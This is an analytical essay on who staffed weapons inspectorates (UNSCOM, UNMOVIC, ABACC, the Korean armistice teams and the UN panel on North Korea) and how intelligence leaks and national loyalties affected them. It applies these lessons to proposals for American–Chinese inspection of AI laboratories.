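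Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekéus in July 1997, knew that members of his staff were leaking assessments and reports to their governments. He told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he did not mean Americans. Someone, apparently Russian, also warned Iraq about early inspections until UNSCOM found the leak and changed its procedures. Borrowed staff could therefore help the inspected state cheat as well as expose its secrets.

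### What Iraq alleged and what Washington admitted

Iraq accused UNSCOM of working for American intelligence long before any newspaper did. In October 1997 it demanded that UNSCOM withdraw its American staff, and the next month it expelled them. Butler pulled out almost everyone else rather than let Iraq choose his team, and the Americans returned with the others about a week later. In January 1998 Iraq refused to cooperate with a team led by Scott Ritter, the former Marine officer who had worked at Votkinsk. Butler called the charges against Ritter unfounded, according to *UNSCOM Chairman Defends Weapons Inspector's Impartiality* (Aita, 1998). Iraq also made absurd accusations, including that the UN had brought germs into the country to infect Iraqis, which made its more plausible ones easier to dismiss.

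UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing. On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe published the first detailed press reports that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence listen in on the forces guarding President Saddam Hussein. The Post also reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had convincing evidence of this. His spokesman replied that Annan had "only rumours", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999).

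American officials at first denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Within two days officials were describing UNSCOM's eavesdropping operation in a Washington Post article, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* They said Ritter had asked Israeli intelligence in 1995 for radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry, and Ekéus had approved their use in 1996. For two years inspectors recorded coded Iraqi radio traffic and had the recordings delivered by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States, whose analysts decoded them.

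In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals to the National Security Agency, its eavesdropping service. Officials said they gave Butler and Duelfer any information about banned weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. They argued that the extra information was an unavoidable bonus, because the same units protected both the weapons and the president and used the same encrypted frequencies. Ekéus had foreseen this problem and had briefed members of the Security Council on it in early 1997.

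Ritter, who had resigned in August 1998, defended the operation as it had been before the takeover. He told Lynch that the UN had run it and that his team threw away anything it learned about Saddam Hussein's personal safety. He complained that since 1998 Washington had received everything and passed nothing back. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM, and had replaced the portable scanners because Iraq might have harmed inspectors caught with them.

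Ritter went further in a forthcoming book, which the New York Times described in February. He claimed that the CIA had placed covert operatives on inspection teams, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* He wrote that one team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. He did not offer proof of all this. American officials had already told the New York Times that spies had worked undercover on the teams, as Solomon recalls in *War and Forgetfulness*, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a team might have organised a coup.

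The most serious press report appeared in the Washington Post on 2 March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains how it differed from what officials had admitted. UNSCOM had video cameras in Iraqi factories that sent pictures to Baghdad, and the American technicians who ran the transmission system had reportedly hidden antennas in it. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with its search for banned weapons. The Post relied on unnamed officials and on documents, and the White House would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told. The report is probably accurate, but there is less public evidence for it than for the radio scanners.

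Butler's denials narrowed over time. On 6 January he said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody and denied handing over an intelligence operation to the Americans. Days later he told Riley (1999), in *Now Butler Admits UN May Have Fed Iraqi Secrets to US*, that somebody could in theory have diverted UNSCOM's work to other purposes, but that he knew of no such case. By July he accepted that there was a credible argument that somebody had tried to use UNSCOM's equipment to collect extra signals. He said he had refused some offers of help and had reduced UNSCOM's use of foreign intelligence in 1998. His account and Washington's are compatible if he regarded the intercepts he received as help for UNSCOM and did not know what else the Americans were keeping.

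### Giving intelligence and gathering it

Even inspectors with the right to go anywhere need information about where to look. Security Council resolutions asked governments to help UNSCOM, and some supplied satellite photographs and reports from defectors. One informant helped inspectors identify giant magnets that Iraq was using to enrich uranium. None of this required an inspector to work for a government. The table shows how far UNSCOM's other dealings with intelligence services departed from this kind of help.

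| Activity | Who ran it | Who received the raw material | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and defectors' reports | Governments | Governments, which chose what to share | Undisputed |
| Flights by an American U-2 spy plane | The United States, over places UNSCOM named | UNSCOM kept copies of the film | Undisputed |
| Portable radio scanners, 1996–97 | UNSCOM | Britain, Israel and the United States | American officials confirmed it |
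| Automatic radio interception from 1998 | The United States | The United States, which passed on a selection | American officials confirmed it, but Butler denied giving up control |
| Antennas hidden in the video system | American technicians | The United States | Press report from unnamed officials |

UNSCOM lost control of the radio operation because it could not decode what it recorded. Even in 1996 and 1997, when its own inspectors did the recording, three governments could read the results before it did. After the takeover, it could not tell what it was missing, because the Americans gave it only partial transcripts, whereas Israel had provided complete ones. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that Washington arranged for them to visit the National Security Agency to see the raw material. An AI inspectorate would face the same risk if it collected training records from Chinese data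 centres but needed an American laboratory to analyse them.

A rule about inspectors' nationality would have prevented only part of the spying. It would have kept out Ritter, but Washington also kept him out, because he had married a Russian and the Justice Department was investigating whether he had given secrets to Israel. Technicians were responsible for the hidden antennas, so replacing every American inspector would have made no difference if Americans still maintained the cameras. Checking equipment at the border, as escorts did under the US–Russian missile treaties, offers better protection. In 2002 the Security Council denied Iraq this protection by giving inspectors the right to bring in equipment without a search.

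Iraq also had reason to fear attack. Lynch noted that the December 1998 bombing had hit several of the security organisations UNSCOM had been investigating, but he could not establish whether the intercepts had helped to choose the targets. According to *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Squassoni 2003), some of Iraq's complaints that inspectors gathered intelligence, in some cases for air strikes, were later substantiated.

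### The reform of 2000

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees instead of people on loan wherever possible. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a Swede who had led the IAEA for sixteen years, became its chairman.

UNMOVIC's organisational plan, published in April (United Nations, 2000), made most of its staff UN employees. The UN Charter bars UN employees from taking instructions from governments, and the IAEA's Statute does the same for that agency's staff. Experts paid by their governments could serve only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. For extra help, UNMOVIC would keep lists of specialists it had trained and give them UN contracts when it called them up.

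Recruiters had to follow much the same rules on competence and geographical spread as the IAEA. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and the rest had to apply for the new jobs like anyone else. In *Anticipating Inspections*, Blix told Scoblic and Rice that some governments wanted a completely fresh start, but that he insisted on keeping some people who remembered the earlier work. Training covered weapons technology, civilian industry, Iraqi sensitivities and how to behave in a confrontation.

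The plan also required that intelligence flow only from governments to UNMOVIC, which would trade nothing in return. Only the chairman and one office could receive it. Blix thought that UNSCOM had let intelligence in through too many channels. The official in charge of the office would judge whether a tip was reliable and useful, and would share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. Blix also let governments decide how widely the intelligence they supplied could be shared, so that they would not be afraid to provide it. He promised to dismiss anyone he found working for another agency.

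Information could still reach governments in two ways. UNMOVIC was allowed to tell intelligence services what it was interested in, and asking about a particular factory would reveal that inspectors suspected it. UNMOVIC also reported to the Security Council, whose members included the United States and Britain. Blix acknowledged that UNMOVIC, unlike the IAEA, had no agreement with the inspected state to keep its information confidential. He therefore relied on a narrow mandate, under which his inspectors would look for banned weapons but not for Saddam Hussein or Iraq's air defences.

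### Who the inspectors were in 2002

Iraq did not let UNMOVIC in until November 2002, under threat of an American invasion. By then UNMOVIC had roughly 270 inspectors from 48 countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. UNMOVIC would not confirm their nationalities, but press reports counted 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. Americans therefore made up 10% of the total, compared with about 20% at UNSCOM, by The Independent's estimate. Nationals of the four countries still made up almost a third of the inspectors. The Arab League complained that at most three were Arabs.

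UNMOVIC's break with governments was less complete than the plan suggested. The UN paid all the staff, but governments had put forward about half of them and UNMOVIC had recruited the rest through advertisements, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002). Only 67 people formed the core staff in New York. Most of the others kept their jobs at home and agreed to come to Iraq at short notice for three months at a time. Squassoni reports that some Americans took leave from government posts and kept their benefits. These inspectors had UN contracts while they were in Iraq, but they knew they would return to their government jobs.

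*NSC Papers on Providing Support to UNMOVIC* (Luti, 2002) includes a draft letter to Blix that Luti circulated within the Pentagon. The draft accepted that the inspections should keep their UN character and suggested that the United States could provide more staff through the arrangement that let serving American soldiers work in the UN Secretariat. That would have brought back secondment, the practice Blix was trying to limit. According to another paper in the set, new chemical, biological and missile inspectors were expected to need UNMOVIC's training first, and the next course did not start until 27 January 2003, almost three months away.

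### What the UN gave up in expertise

Squassoni reports that critics of UN contracts see little reason for a senior weapons scientist to give up a secure job and a pension for a short UN post with no career prospects. They also argue that governments that lend fewer people may share less intelligence, and that governments have less incentive to share any when they get nothing in return.

Three-quarters of UNMOVIC's inspectors had never inspected Iraq before. Tim McCarthy, who took part in 15 UNSCOM inspections, told The Christian Science Monitor that he had needed five or six visits to begin to grasp the scope of Iraq's weapons programmes. UNMOVIC had 60 days to make its first report to the Security Council.

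Nevertheless, the new inspectors worked fast, carrying out 750 inspections with the IAEA at 550 sites by mid-March 2003, or about seven a day. Blix told Pomper and Kerr, in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, that Iraq never denied them access, though it had often denied access to UNSCOM. He also said that intelligence tips had led to finds in only three cases, none of them involving weapons of mass destruction. If so, UNMOVIC lost little by having weaker ties to the intelligence services, at least in those months.

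This record answers the complaint about speed better than the one about expertise. Iraq admitted the inspectors partly because an American army was gathering on its border, and it might have admitted inspectors on loan for the same reason. American search teams later established that there was no hidden stockpile, so nobody can tell whether UNMOVIC's newcomers would have recognised one. The record does show that they could resist pressure to make a false accusation. Blix repeatedly and correctly warned the Security Council that weapons Iraq could not account for did not necessarily exist, though the United States invaded anyway.

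### What a new employer can change

A UN contract makes the UN the inspector's only lawful employer. The UN chooses the inspector, pays the salary and can end the appointment, and an inspector whose government asks for a private report has a legal ground to refuse. These are advantages over UNSCOM's system, in which an inspector who refused might have annoyed the government that was their only source of pay.

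The contract does not change how inspectors see the world. In Tucker's experience at UNSCOM, French and Russian colleagues tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while Americans and Britons were much more sceptical. A mixed team can make use of these differences. A contract also cannot protect an inspector's relatives at home or guarantee the inspector's next job. The Soviet Union kept tight control over its citizens at the UN even while the UN was paying them.

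When Iraq's foreign minister asked Blix to guarantee that there would be no more spies, Blix replied that UNMOVIC could never rule out infiltration. The reform was partly meant to reassure Iraq's government, but in January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused the new inspectors of intelligence work too.

Direct recruitment can make spies harder to detect. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as the government knew, seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC, which did not have to tell the government whom it hired or what their qualifications were (Hansard, 2002). This kept the British government at a distance from British inspectors, but that government also held the best records on their past. UNMOVIC's plan had rules on training and confidentiality but did not provide for its own background checks.

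## Argentina, Brazil and Korea: bodies staffed from both sides

The UN tried to loosen its inspectors' ties to their governments. Three bodies instead accepted those ties and tried to balance them by giving rivals matching places. The nuclear agency that Argentina and Brazil share has worked since 1991. The commission that supervised the Korean armistice lost its inspection teams within three years. A UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea lasted fifteen years, until Russia vetoed its renewal.

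### An agency with two of everyone

Argentina and Brazil competed for decades to lead South America in nuclear technology. By the late 1980s each had built a uranium enrichment plant in secret, and neither had joined the NPT. In July 1991 they signed a treaty that renounced nuclear weapons and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its headquarters are in Rio de Janeiro, and it covers military as well as civilian nuclear work. ABACC lists 77 facilities under its safeguards, 51 of them in Argentina.

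Brazilians inspect the Argentine sites and Argentines inspect the Brazilian ones, an arrangement known as crossed inspection. It resembles party-on-party inspection, except that the inspectors work for a joint body, which selects them for each visit and evaluates their reports.

Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who was then a planning officer at ABACC and later ran it, described the system in a mid-1990s talk included in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. A Commission with two members from each country supervises the agency. In practice, each government sent the head of its nuclear authority and a diplomat. A small permanent staff, the Secretariat, works under the Commission. Each of its technical departments had one Argentine and one Brazilian officer, and the top post alternated between the two countries each year.

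The inspectors are not permanent staff. In Marzo's time there were about 70, half from each country, and most had jobs in their own country's nuclear industry or its regulator. The governments suggested names, the Commission approved a list, and the Secretariat picked inspectors from it for each visit. A government could therefore leave an awkward expert off the list, but it could not decide who went where. The Secretariat tried to send one specialist in safeguards and one person who designed or ran the same kind of plant at home. The safeguards specialist would study the books and measurements, while the plant expert was more likely to notice if somebody had altered the plant.

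The inspectors' home employers kept paying their salaries, and ABACC paid their travel costs and a generous daily allowance. The inspectors were on secondment, but only for days at a time. The permanent officers earned about twice what they would have made in a similar job at home, which Marzo thought helped keep them independent.

He also said that inspectors were proud to represent their country, a feeling the IAEA's Statute would discourage. Crossed inspection makes use of that pride, since an Argentine who overlooked a Brazilian bomb programme would endanger Argentina. Leaks remain a risk, because the Argentines who best understand a Brazilian fuel plant work at a competing one.

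The agency also sent Brazilian samples to Argentine laboratories and Argentine samples to Brazilian ones. It paired officials from the two countries except where doing so might have warned the host. When Marzo's Argentine counterpart planned a surprise visit to a Brazilian enrichment plant, he told Marzo only that it would happen within the next four weeks, and gave him no other details until it was over.

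### The trial year

The two governments first planned a simpler system, in which each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other country. Their experts drafted common rules for nuclear accounting on that basis during 1990. On 28 November the two presidents approved the rules and gave officials 45 days to take the first steps, according to the text in *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina* (Burns, 1990). By mid-January each country was to give the other a list of its nuclear facilities and a declaration of its nuclear material, and to inspect the other's central register.

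The governments started with paperwork, which showed how much material each had but little about how its machines worked. Mutual inspections continued provisionally until the treaty took effect in December 1991. ABACC then increased its inspections gradually, from 11 in 1992 to 35 in 1993 and 186 in 1994. Brazil's Congress took two years to approve a further agreement with the IAEA, and Marzo was glad of this because it gave ABACC time to prepare. An AI agreement could begin in the same way, with an exchange of chip inventories and a few visits to check them, before anyone asked to enter a laboratory.

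The governments dropped the plan for direct inspection because a discrepancy at a Brazilian plant would have become an accusation by Argentina. Negotiators feared that this could start a conflict, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of ABACC based on archives and interviews. The title comes from a former Brazilian naval officer, who compared the agency to the cotton wool that keeps two crystals from knocking together.

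Julio Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, put it more strongly in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales, 1995), writing that accepting inspectors only from the former rival "was too much" for either country. This overstates it a little, since both had accepted such inspectors during the trial year, but they evidently did not want the arrangement to be permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were far more hostile to each other, did not object to it for their missile inspections. Perhaps two governments that are becoming friends have more to lose from an open accusation than two that already distrust each other.

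### Hiding the centrifuges

Brazil enriches uranium with centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast to separate the lighter form of the metal, uranium-235, which reactors and bombs need. It considers their design a valuable secret. The first plant was also on a naval base, near other military installations that inspectors had no reason to see. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges, so inspectors had to find ways to check the plant without seeing the machines.

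Inspectors can do much of this by measuring what goes in and what comes out. Suppose an operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235, and declares that the plant makes reactor fuel at 4% and leaves waste at 0.3%. No uranium disappears inside, so the quantity of fuel must be 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3), or about 111 kg, with 889 kg of waste. Inspectors can weigh the containers and test samples without seeing a centrifuge. If they find only 101 kg of fuel, they know about 10 kg is missing.

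The method fails if the operator feeds in undeclared uranium or reconnects the machines between visits to make bomb material. ABACC therefore began unannounced inspections of the naval plant in 1995. The operator could delay the inspectors by at most two hours, and the visit would go ahead even if no official from Brazil's nuclear authority arrived in time.

The panels caused a public dispute in 2004, when Brazil was preparing to open a larger plant at Resende. The IAEA wanted a better view, partly to make sure no hidden pipe carried uranium away. Some foreign analysts suspected that Brazil was hiding parts copied from a European design. After months of talks, Brazil let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but kept the centrifuges covered.

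This is one of the best examples of managed access at a plant whose technology a visitor might want to copy. It works because uranium is conserved, and nothing in AI is conserved in a similar way. A data centre's electricity meter, for example, would not show whether the chips were doing permitted or forbidden work.

### Why the IAEA inspects as well

A joint agency can satisfy both members and still leave outsiders suspicious. In the 1980s some American and Western European observers feared that Argentina and Brazil might build a bomb together. Carasales accepted that outsiders could not rule this out, because inspections by a two-nation body might be superficial or even "a cover for collusion". Therefore, in December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994.

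The text circulated by the Conference on Disarmament (1992) entitles the IAEA to make its own measurements but requires the agency to take account of how well the joint system works. The text's rules on secrets and on refusing inspectors follow INFCIRC/153, except that the two countries accept or refuse IAEA inspectors through ABACC.

The IAEA and ABACC have to reach independent conclusions without duplicating each other's work, and Marzo found these aims hard to reconcile. Five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a small laboratory that held a few kilograms of natural uranium. IAEA inspectors insisted on bringing their own radiation instruments from Vienna, he said, but borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. Relations later improved, and the IAEA adopted auditing software that ABACC had developed.

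The IAEA's presence is also the best reason to believe ABACC's results, because ABACC has never publicly accused either of its members of wrongdoing. For 2016, for example, ABACC (2017) reported 111 inspections, 55 in Argentina and 56 in Brazil, and no sign that either country had diverted nuclear material. If ABACC had worked alone, outsiders could not tell whether the two countries had behaved honestly or the inspectors had been tactful. An inspectorate made up only of Americans and Chinese would face similar doubts from Europe, India and Japan, which might suspect the two leaders of overlooking each other's violations to stay ahead of everyone else.

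### Had the rivals already made peace?

Critics of ABACC as a model argue that it resulted from a reconciliation, so it offers little to countries that still distrust each other. The dates mostly support this argument. Argentina and Brazil settled a bitter dispute over river dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Brazil quietly helped Argentina in its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. By 1985, civilians had replaced the military rulers of both countries, and over the next three years the two presidents visited each other's secret enrichment plants and agreed to integrate their economies.

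All this happened without any formal inspections. Carasales noted that the word "inspection" did not appear in any document the two countries signed until 1989. He also pointed out that they had been competitors but not enemies, and had last fought each other in the 1820s. ABACC itself traces its origins to trust-building that was already under way.

Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* credits the agency with creating the confidence that the two countries needed to establish themselves as states without nuclear weapons. The claim has some merit, because real suspicion remained in 1990. Brazil's armed forces had apparently dug a shaft in the Amazon for a nuclear test, and President Fernando Collor ceremonially closed it only in September of that year. His predecessor had discussed mutual inspections with Argentina but put off a formal system because the military resisted. Inspections also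 obliged later presidents to continue cooperation that had depended on their predecessors' goodwill. The inspections have continued even when the presidents were on bad terms, as in 2024, when Lula and Milei were exchanging insults.

On balance, the objection is right about how ABACC began. The agency consolidated a peace that politicians had made by other means, and no crisis between its members has tested it. Marzo's favourite success story shows how much it depends on goodwill. When an operator refused to give inspectors information, the Secretariat told the Commission, whose diplomat told the foreign minister, who told the president. The president ordered the operator to cooperate, and ABACC had its answer within about a week. The IAEA might have waited three months for its Board to meet. But the procedure was fast only because the president wanted the inspectors to succeed. Marzo said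 he did not know what would happen if relations between the two countries went bad.

### Two against two in Korea

The Korean armistice shows what can happen to equal staffing when relations are bad from the start. In July 1953 it ended three years of fighting between the United Nations Command, an American-led force that defended South Korea, and the armies of North Korea and China. The armistice barred both sides from reinforcing their armies and allowed them to replace worn-out weapons only one for one with the same type. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance.

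The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose forces had not fought in Korea, regardless of which side it favored. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both allies of the Soviet Union. The communist side had also wanted the Soviet Union, and the UN Command had nominated Norway. The two sides agreed to drop both countries, which left a commission of four with no member to break a tie.

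The commission oversaw twenty inspection teams. Five stayed at ports and railway towns in the North and five at ports and towns in the South. These ten checked each side's reports against what they saw arriving. The other ten were mobile and waited to investigate suspected violations elsewhere. Each team had at least four officers, half from countries chosen by one side and half from countries chosen by the other, and could split into pairs with one officer from each half.

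On paper, the inspection teams in Korea resembled the mixed American and Chinese team in which each member can refuse to sign a false report, but half of every team in Korea had reason to protect the host. Swedish and Swiss officers complained that in the North they saw only what their escorts wanted them to see, and that their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues blocked or narrowed investigations there. A North Korean pilot who defected with his fighter in September 1953 reported that his side was smuggling in aircraft. The Poles and Czechoslovaks replied that it was the UN Command that was breaking the rules. The commission passed both accounts up without making a finding.

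When a team must agree before it can report a violation, a deadlock lets the violator carry on, much as a clean report would. A rule that protects equally against false accusations and false clearances may therefore favour whichever side is cheating. ABACC's crossed teams avoid this problem on site because they include no citizens of the inspected country. The host's officials can accompany the inspectors, but the inspectors do not need their signatures.

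### Spying charges and the end of the Korean inspections

In the South, governments worried more about leaks than about deadlock. Polish and Czechoslovak officers lived beside the harbours and airfields that American forces would use if the war resumed, and South Korea accused them of spying. Little evidence of this is public, but officers from the Soviet bloc almost certainly told their governments what they saw. Information could also leak to the American side, as a Polish interpreter with the commission defected in September 1953 and could tell the Americans about his own delegation.

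Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, had opposed the armistice and wanted the Poles and Czechoslovaks out. In 1954 and 1955 large crowds demonstrated outside the teams' compounds, and some protesters tried to break in. American soldiers had to protect the Polish and Czechoslovak officers from citizens of South Korea, a US ally. Sweden and Switzerland were also losing patience and asked for the commission to be abolished or made much smaller. In 1955 the two sides reduced the number of teams.

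On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would no longer allow inspections in the South, citing obstruction in the North. The teams there withdrew in early June, and those in the North followed soon afterwards. The commission remained in the border zone, where Swiss and Swedish officers still serve, but it could no longer check what arrived anywhere else.

Equal numbers of inspectors worked in North and South Korea, but the South was inspected more thoroughly. Almost everything the UN Command used came by sea or air into a few large ports and bases, where the teams could easily watch it. North Korea has a long land border with China, and trains could unload at places where no team was stationed. An American–Chinese agreement could have the same defect if, for example, one country's chips were in a few large data centres and the other's were spread among many small ones. The UN Command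 also wanted the inspectors gone so that it could bring in new weapons. It renounced the limit on them in June 1957, and by early 1958 the United States had brought nuclear-capable artillery and rockets into South Korea.

### The panel on North Korea

Half a century later, the UN Security Council put Americans, Chinese and Russians on the same investigative staff. After North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, it created a panel of experts to report on how governments and companies were evading sanctions on the country. Panel members visited other countries, with those governments' permission, to examine seized cargo, interview officials and trace ships and bank accounts, but they never inspected North Korea itself.

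The UN Secretary-General appointed up to seven experts in consultation with the Council's sanctions committee. The resolution did not reserve seats by nationality, but in practice the members came from the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, whose governments put them forward. In 2013 the Council added an eighth seat, which went to a South African and later to a Singaporean. Members held UN contracts and were supposed to act independently, but the contracts were short, and each expert usually needed a government's support to get and keep the job.

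The panel worked best when the evidence implicated only governments that had no expert on it. In July 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship and found Cuban fighter aircraft and missile parts under sacks of sugar. The panel examined the cargo and reported in 2014 that the shipment had broken the sanctions, although Cuba insisted it was only sending the weapons for repair. The American, Chinese and Russian members could all endorse that conclusion.

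The panel had more trouble agreeing on findings about its experts' own countries. According to a report leaked in May 2011, North Korea and Iran had exchanged missile technology through a neighbouring country, which diplomats identified as China. The Chinese expert did not sign the report, and China blocked its official publication. Katsuhisa Furukawa, a Japanese member of the panel from 2011 to 2016, later wrote that Chinese and Russian colleagues had resisted findings that embarrassed their governments. Some later reports recorded such disagreements in a footnote, which noted that one or two experts found the evidence insufficient.

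In 2018 Russia objected to parts of an interim report that described illegal transfers of oil at sea and implicated Russians, and the panel changed the text. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of editing an independent report and refused to accept the new version, so neither version was officially published. The sanctions committee worked by consensus, so any of the Council's fifteen members could block publication, even if an expert protecting its interests had lost the argument within the panel.

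Many of the panel's findings became public anyway, because drafts regularly leaked to journalists. This made it harder for a government to bury a report, but Russia and China could complain about the leaks instead of answering the evidence. Leaks also endangered ongoing investigations, as did hackers, who broke into one expert's computer in 2017 and appeared to know a good deal about how the panel worked.

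### The Russian veto and the replacement team

The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and it continued to do so after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even as relations among the permanent members steadily worsened. By early 2024, though, the panel was investigating North Korean weapons that Russia was using against Ukraine. Russia demanded that the sanctions themselves expire unless the Council renewed them. On 28 March it vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained.

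The panel closed on 30 April. In its last days, three of its experts reported to the sanctions committee that debris from a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January was North Korean. One of the Council's permanent members was therefore breaking the sanctions and could also dismiss the people investigating it.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. China and Russia are not members, so they cannot delay its reports. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, that October, covered North Korean hacking and overseas computer workers.

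The new team can openly state findings that the panel struggled to publish. But it has no UN mandate, and Russia dismisses it as illegitimate. When a Russian expert on the panel had signed a finding against North Korea, Russia could not easily call it Western propaganda. The new team's founders gave up that advantage to escape the veto, which was sensible once Russia had made it impossible to keep the advantage and avoid the veto.

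### Why only one of the three lasted

| | ABACC | Korean inspection teams | North Korea panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who visited a site | Citizens of the other country | Officers chosen by both sides | Experts from rival powers and others |
| What a split could do | Block the Commission, but not the IAEA | Prevent a finding | Weaken a finding or add a dissent |
| Who could keep a report from the public | The two governments | Either pair of countries could prevent a joint report | Any member of the Security Council |
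| How one side could end the work | Leave the treaty | Refuse access | Veto the yearly renewal, if a permanent member |
| Relations between the rivals | Friendly before it started | An unfinished war | Tolerable, then hostile |

Relations between the rivals probably mattered most. ABACC's Commission has two members from each side, like the commission in Korea, so equal numbers at the top cannot explain why only one of them lasted. Argentina and Brazil both wanted clean results that other countries would believe. In Korea, each side wanted to restrain its enemy while keeping its own options open. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of good relations and good rules, especially since friendly governments find it easier to agree on good rules.

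The rules still made some difference. The panel produced useful work for years among governments that disagreed about much else, partly because its experts could investigate without a new vote on every case. Its main weakness was that its mandate expired each year unless nine Council members voted to renew it and no permanent member vetoed the renewal. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia could not have closed the panel with its veto, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed any attempt to close it.

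An American–Chinese inspectorate could apply the same idea to each stage of its work. Scheduled visits would go ahead unless both governments agreed to cancel them, and the body would continue until both agreed to close it. A government could still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would be openly breaking the agreement rather than casting a vote that the agreement allows.

A neutral fifth member could break ties, but whenever the two sides disagreed, that person would decide alone whether a superpower had cheated. Both governments would fight over the appointment, as they did over the meaning of neutrality in 1953. It may be easier to do without a vote and let each group of inspectors submit its own account, which the other could not block. Governments would still argue about what had happened, but a single inspector could no longer prevent a suspected violation from being reported.

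## What AI verification proposals say about who would inspect

Researchers have described in some detail what AI inspectors should see, but have written very little about who the inspectors should be. Two of the most detailed proposals would use American and Chinese inspectors, much as the missile treaties used Americans and Russians, but don't explain how either government would choose or vet them. Other researchers want hardware and cryptography to do most of the checking. Inspectors would then learn less, but both countries would have to trust the people who build and maintain the equipment.

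### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes the most intrusive arrangement, called whole-lab inspection. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Under their plan, Chinese inspectors would work inside American AI companies, and American inspectors inside Chinese ones. They could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, but could not change anything. They could also walk around offices and data centres, examine equipment and question employees.

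According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments. A company could therefore give inspectors accounts on its own systems. Inspectors couldn't read all the records, so they might have AI agents search for possible violations and then examine what the agents found.

The access is so broad because Choussat and Khoja want to enforce subtle rules that inspectors could not check by counting chips. One would stop AI systems from designing their successors without human supervision. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most chips and find out whether any were research into better AI. They could also check how long AI agents worked unsupervised and whether any had started a training run. Another rule might limit post-training, the further training that gives a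 model particular skills. Inspectors who saw the training material could tell whether it taught medicine, which an agreement might allow, or programming, which it might not.

Choussat and Khoja do not discuss how many inspectors this would take, how governments would vet them, or whether a host could refuse them. If China could refuse anyone, it could keep out the few Americans able to recognise disguised research, as Iran did with the IAEA's enrichment specialists. But it might have to give an American intelligence officer an account on a laboratory's message system if it could refuse almost nobody. In their missile treaties, the United States and Russia agreed to refuse inspectors only on narrow grounds, but the host country's escorts controlled nearly everything the inspectors saw.

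Choussat and Khoja rely on the same precedent, arguing that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But the host countries covered the warheads before inspectors counted them. Reading an AI laboratory's logs and code is closer to reading a warhead's design documents, which neither side ever allowed.

### Would inspectors learn more than spies?

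Choussat and Khoja expect the objection that inspectors would steal secrets, and reply that inspectors would add little to the theft already going on. Secrets spread as employees change jobs, publish research and share discoveries on internal message boards. Companies could stop some of this, but a determined state could still bribe or coerce staff, break into networks, or hide spyware in equipment before delivery. They conclude that any country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival, with or without inspectors.

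Some kinds of knowledge spread much further than others. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general relationship between a model's abilities and the computing power, data and design behind it. That supports sharing industry-wide measurements, but a Chinese company may still not know which of an American company's experiments failed last month. Engineers who change jobs probably also carry more secrets between companies in the same country than between the United States and China.

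The claim that companies cannot keep a determined state out has better support. Harack and colleagues, drawing on a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, report that few if any institutions could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable attackers. Still, an inspector under this plan could search the files every day and question the engineer who wrote them, whereas a thief usually gets only some of the files, may not know which are current, and cannot ask anyone to explain them.

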